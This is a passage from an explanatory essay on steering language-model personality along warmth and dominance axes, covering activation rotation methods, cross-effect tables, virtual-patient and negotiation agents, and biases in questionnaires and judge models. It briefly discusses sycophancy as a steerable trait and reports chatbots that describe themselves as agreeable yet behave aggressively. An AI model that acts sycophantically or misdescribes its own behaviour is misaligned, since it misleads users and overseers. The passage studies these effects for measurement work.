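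Scaling both vectors to length 1 makes them geometrically equal, but they can still change behaviour by different amounts. Suppose the warmth vector then raises warmth by 0.8 points, while the dominance vector raises dominance by only 0.4. The mixture for 315 degrees would shift behaviour towards 333 degrees, and the developer would have to double the dominance part to correct it. The developer therefore has to measure each vector's effect before mixing them.

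The directions must also be at right angles. If friendly text tends to be less bossy, *w* and *d* might have a cosine of −0.3. At the same setting of the strength slider, the push would then have a length of 1.14 towards 315 degrees but only 0.84 towards 45 degrees. Removing the overlap with *w* from *d* fixes this but changes what *d* represents.

Another method turns activations instead of adding to them. *Angular Steering* (2025) takes the part of an activation that lies in a chosen plane, rotates it to a target angle and leaves the rest alone. If *x* is the activation, *p* is its part in the plane, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new activation is

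*x* − *p* + |*p*| (cos *θ* · *b*₁ + sin *θ* · *b*₂)

*Selective Steering* (2026) builds on the same rotation. One axis of the plane is the direction of a single trait, so turning towards or away from it makes that trait stronger or weaker. The angle is therefore not a position on the interpersonal circle. If *b*₁ were warmth and *b*₂ dominance, the angle would set the interpersonal style, while the length of *p*, which corresponds to the amplitude, would stay the same.

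The method has done poorly with sycophancy. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tried angles from −90 to 150 degrees at one layer and reports an average gain of only 2.2 percentage points. It attributes this to the rotation sending every activation to the same angle regardless of the input. A plane of warmth and dominance might work better than the one tested, which was built from the sycophancy direction, but it would have the same problem. A good assistant varies its style with the situation, and a fixed angle would remove that variation, while adding a direction shifts the style and keeps the variation.

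Another difficulty with rotation is that it measures angles from the zero point of the activation space. If a model's activations are all far out on the warm side, even its coldest answers will have an angle near 0. Subtracting the model's average activation before rotating, and adding it back afterwards, would put the centre of the circle at the model's usual behaviour.

To test whether steering by angle works, a researcher could steer a model towards each of the eight octants in turn, score it on all eight each time, and apply the structural summary to the changes in the scores. If the traits form a true circle, steering towards 90 degrees should produce changes that peak at 90 degrees, with zero elevation and a high *R*². A peak at 135 degrees would mean that the supposed dominance direction was also making the model cold.

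### Systems that already use warmth and dominance

In *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026) built a virtual patient for training medical staff. It uses a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by rules. The patient has five levels of dominance and five of warmth, giving 25 possible styles, and each level adds a paragraph of instructions to the model's prompt. After each message, GPT-4.1 mini scores the user's dominance and warmth. The program then draws the patient's next level on each axis at random, with probabilities that strongly favour the current level so that the patient's manner doesn't change abruptly.

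Forty users tried to arrange an appointment with a patient who was initially dominant and uncooperative. Most users were friendly, and the patient gradually became friendly too. The patient also became less dominant, while the users became only slightly more submissive. In conversations of more than 15 turns, some users grew frustrated and more dominant, and the patient sometimes returned to its initial dominance instead of giving way.

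Pielage and colleagues conclude that the system reproduces complementarity, the tendency of people to respond to warmth with warmth and to dominance with submission. But they programmed the patient to follow these rules, so only the users' behaviour could provide new evidence. They also report no comparison with a patient whose style stayed fixed. The study does show that a prompt-based system can change its position on two axes during a conversation.

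It doesn't show that the axes are independent. One of the instructions for low dominance tells the model to be cautious and easily influenced, "but polite and cooperative". Politeness and cooperation are warm traits, so this instruction probably moves the patient towards 315 degrees instead of 270. The 25 styles also form a square grid, not a circle. Its corners are 1.41 times as far from the centre as the extremes of a single axis, so a patient set to maximum warmth and maximum dominance would have a more pronounced style than one set to maximum warmth alone.

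Negotiation research has used the same two axes. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which entrants wrote prompts for AI agents that bargained with one another. GPT-4.5 scored how strongly each prompt emphasised dominance, from 0 to 100, and the researchers scored warmth in a similar way. Warmth was associated with success in the competition. Dominant agents claimed more of the value in their agreements, but dominance had no significant effect on other outcomes. A single scale from nice to tough would have hidden this difference. However, the scores measure what the prompts emphasised, not how the agents behaved, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways.

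Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose giving negotiating agents coordinates, such as a warmth of 50 out of 100 and a dominance of 50. Researchers could then map how good the results are at each position, including high warmth with high dominance, which many theories of negotiation recommend but people rarely sustain. They report no new experiments. They also warn that the same numbers may produce different behaviour in different models, and that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not have the same effect as raising it from 70 to 80. If the steps aren't equal, the angle calculated from a pair of coordinates isn't meaningful.

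*Seamless Interaction* (2025), a large audiovisual dataset of conversations between two people, comes closer to using the full circle. It divides interpersonal stances into eight regions, such as "outgoing/friendly" for warm dominance and "modest/accommodating" for warm submission. Its example for submission is "timid/lazy", but laziness is part of low conscientiousness, which lies outside the circle's plane, so a score based on that label would measure more than submission.

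Big Five scores can also set a model's position on the circle. In *PsychAdapter*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a small add-on that feeds a number for each trait into every layer of a language model. Under the idealised human rotation, a style at angle *δ* and distance *k* from the centre requires an extraversion of *k* cos(*δ* − 45°) and an agreeableness of *k* cos(*δ* + 45°). A warm-submissive style at 315° therefore requires average extraversion and an agreeableness of *k*.

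The published examples suggest that this conversion is unreliable. At high agreeableness, the add-on produced affectionate posts about friends and weekend plans, and at low agreeableness it produced insults and swearing. The posts differ mainly in how warm or hostile they are, and the high-agreeableness ones show little sign of deference. This may be because Vu and colleagues trained the add-on on blogs and social media, where people seldom have to defer to anyone. A developer who used the human formula to make an assistant more deferential might only make it more cheerful.

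### Separate dials, a circle or a table of cross-effects

Developers have three basic designs to choose from. The table compares them for eight traits.

| Design | What the developer has to measure | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate dials | 8 effects, one for each trait on itself | Side effects on other traits |
| Circle | 2 directions and 8 octant scores | Traits outside the plane, and single behaviours that break the pattern |
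| Dials with a table of cross-effects | 64 effects, each trait on every trait | Effects that change with strength, prompt or combination |

Separate dials are the easiest to build and the easiest for users to understand, but side effects go unnoticed unless someone tests for them. For example, a warmth dial would not show the extra errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found in models trained for warmth. Such tests are still needed when the directions are made perpendicular, as Ogasawara and colleagues found with warmth and sycophancy.

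A circle reduces eight settings to an angle and a strength, and it lets a developer predict side effects on traits nobody has steered. Adding a new trait requires only its angle and its distance from the centre, so Krishna and colleagues' 144 traits take 288 numbers. But the circle doesn't have separate positions for "warm and truthful" and "warm and untruthful", and it can't correct a profile like Model B's. A developer who uses a circle therefore needs separate controls for honesty, care and anything else outside the plane, and has to check whether steering on the circle changes those traits.

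A full table of cross-effects assumes no particular arrangement of the traits, but for 144 traits it would have 20,736 entries, or twice that if upward and downward pushes have different effects. Each entry needs enough test conversations to be reliable, and the developer may have to repeat the work for every new model. The table is manageable for the handful of traits that a company offers as settings, since five traits need only 25 entries.

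The table also shows how to combine pushes so that the side effects cancel. Suppose one unit of warmth steering raises warmth by 1 and sycophancy by 0.5, while one unit of sycophancy steering raises sycophancy by 1 and warmth by 0.4. To raise warmth by 1 and leave sycophancy unchanged, the developer needs amounts *m* and *n* such that

*m* + 0.4*n* = 1

0.5*m* + *n* = 0

The solution is 1.25 units of warmth and −0.625 units of sycophancy. This works even though the cross-effects are unequal, which they couldn't be on a circle.

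The calculation becomes impractical when the traits are closely linked. If both cross-effects were 0.9, the solution would be 5.3 units of warmth and −4.7 of sycophancy, and pushes that strong could ruin the text. Steering experiments on the Big Five have found strong links of this kind. The equations also assume that effects add up and grow in proportion to the push, which often isn't true of side effects.

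A developer can change designs as evidence accumulates. If the entries in a small table follow the cosine rule, two numbers per trait can replace most of a larger table. Traits whose entries break the rule need their own controls. For example, Vaccaro and Curhan ask whether Machiavellianism is just high dominance with low warmth or includes something the circle misses. A developer could test this for a model by including manipulative behaviour alongside the octants in the table.

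### Questionnaires can misplace a model

All three designs depend on accurate scores, and the easiest way to get scores is to give the model a questionnaire. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026) describes a study of seven models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, whose answers made them look more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than a group of 70 people. All three traits are desirable, and assistant training rewards desirable answers. Gregory Serapio-García, who has developed personality tests for chatbots, warns in Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable but still behave aggressively in real tasks with the same prompts.

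The overlap between traits in models' answers is another problem for the circle. In one study of Big Five questionnaires, four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable in language models, with correlations of at least 0.92. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. If extraversion and agreeableness correlate at 0.92 and vary equally, warmth (their sum) has 24 times the variance of dominance (their difference). Measurement error could easily hide the small variation in dominance, so angles calculated from such answers would mean very little.

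Putting models in concrete situations is a better approach. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) uses 3,200 scenarios that cover 20 patterns of behaviour. Each model had a stable and distinct profile, but the profile shifted depending on whether the model was deciding for itself, giving advice or carrying out a task. A model could therefore advise a user to stand firm and still give in when the same user objects to its work. A single point on the circle would average the two behaviours, so a developer should calculate a separate octant profile for each kind of situation.

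The same study found that steering directions taken from the model's reasoning before it answered controlled the intended behaviour more cleanly than directions taken from its answers, which were more likely to change other traits too. If that also holds for warmth and dominance, some cross-effects come from the surface style of the answers used to extract the directions.

### Judge models have their own idea of warmth

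Another model usually scores the behaviour, and such judges do well when the differences are large. Vu and colleagues used their add-on to generate groups of five messages at a low, neutral or high level of a trait, with the low and high levels three standard deviations from the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the level correctly for 93.5% of the Big Five groups, compared with 89.2% for psychologists. In ImpactBench, the judge's verdicts matched the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

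Single messages are much harder to score. Pielage and colleagues had three experts rate 109 short German messages between doctors and patients, then asked models to score the same messages on eleven-point scales. The table shows the average distance between the models' scores and the experts' median rating. The short prompt only defines the ends of the scale, while the long one also mentions the interpersonal circle and gives an example.

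| Judge | Dominance, short prompt | Dominance, long prompt | Warmth, short prompt | Warmth, long prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.72 | 2.61 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.77 | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.09 |

Two random scores on such a scale differ by 3.6 points on average, so GPT-4.1 with the short prompt judged dominance no better than chance. It matched the experts exactly on 2 of 108 messages, whereas random scores would match on about 10, which suggests a consistent bias rather than noise. The longer prompt made Llama worse at judging dominance and better at judging warmth. These are older models and the experts agreed only moderately with each other, but the results show that a judge can be good at one axis and bad at the other.

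GPT-4.1 mini was also the judge in the virtual patient study, so the unclear results for dominance there may partly reflect its errors. A consistent error on one axis can change a style's measured angle. If a message is 3 points warmer than neutral and neither dominant nor submissive, its true angle is 0 degrees. A judge that always scores dominance 2.6 points too low would place it at 319 degrees, near the middle of the warm-submissive octant. A developer would then mistake an ordinary friendly model for an overly accommodating one.

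Judges may also confuse the two axes. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) found that prompts that seemed warm to Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, were more likely to contain "could", "help" and "wondering", while those that seemed cold were more likely to contain "just", "answer", "tell" and "give". The first group suggests tentative requests and the second suggests commands, so part of what counts as warmth here looks like submission. If larger judge models show the same pattern, they will score assertive answers as cold and deferential ones as warm. Warm dominance will then seem rarer than it is, and sycophantic answers will seem warmer than they are.

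Developers can test a judge for this before using it to score a model. They can write pairs of messages, one that asks and one that instructs, and have people confirm that the two are equally warm. If the judge gives the instructions lower warmth scores, the size of the gap shows how far its axes are from a right angle.
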